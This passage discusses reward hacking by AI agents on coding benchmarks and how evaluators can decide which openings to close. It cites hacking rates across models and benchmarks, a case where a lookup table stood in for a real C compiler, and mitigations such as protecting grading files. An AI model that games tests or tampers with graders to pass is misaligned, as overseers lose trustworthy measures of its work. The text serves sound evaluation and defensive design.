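If an agent rarely cheats, an evaluator might reasonably leave some openings. When an agent hacks 0.8% of its runs, hacking can raise its pass rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in most benchmark scores. Closing every opening takes time and may remove tools the task needs. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks.

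That argument works only if the 0.8% rate applies to the evaluation being run. The same four models hacked almost never on EvilGenie and almost always on ImpossibleBench, and harder tasks or a different prompt can also change the rate. A verifier that is adequate for GPT-6.2 Astra may be useless for comparing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Gemini hacks more often and the same opening would inflate its score far more.

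Even a low rate of hacking matters when there are many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of containing a hack, a search over 100 attempts has a 55% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will tend to select a hack, as happened in SpecBench when a lookup table replaced a real C compiler.

Closing an opening often has little downside as well. Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading files and checked the steps more strictly. Across all models, the hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. An evaluator who can make such changes has little reason to rely on the agent's good behaviour instead.

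An agent's good behaviour is more useful for openings that remain because the task requires them. An agent repairing the refund form needs the source code and perhaps the database, so some risk is unavoidable. If the hacking rate was low on similar work with the same access and prompt, the evaluator can reasonably accept that risk, provided they still audit the passing runs and measure the rate again when the model changes.

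A verifier has to meet a higher standard when it supplies rewards for training. A hack that barely affects a test score can still earn a reward, and the agent may then use it more often.
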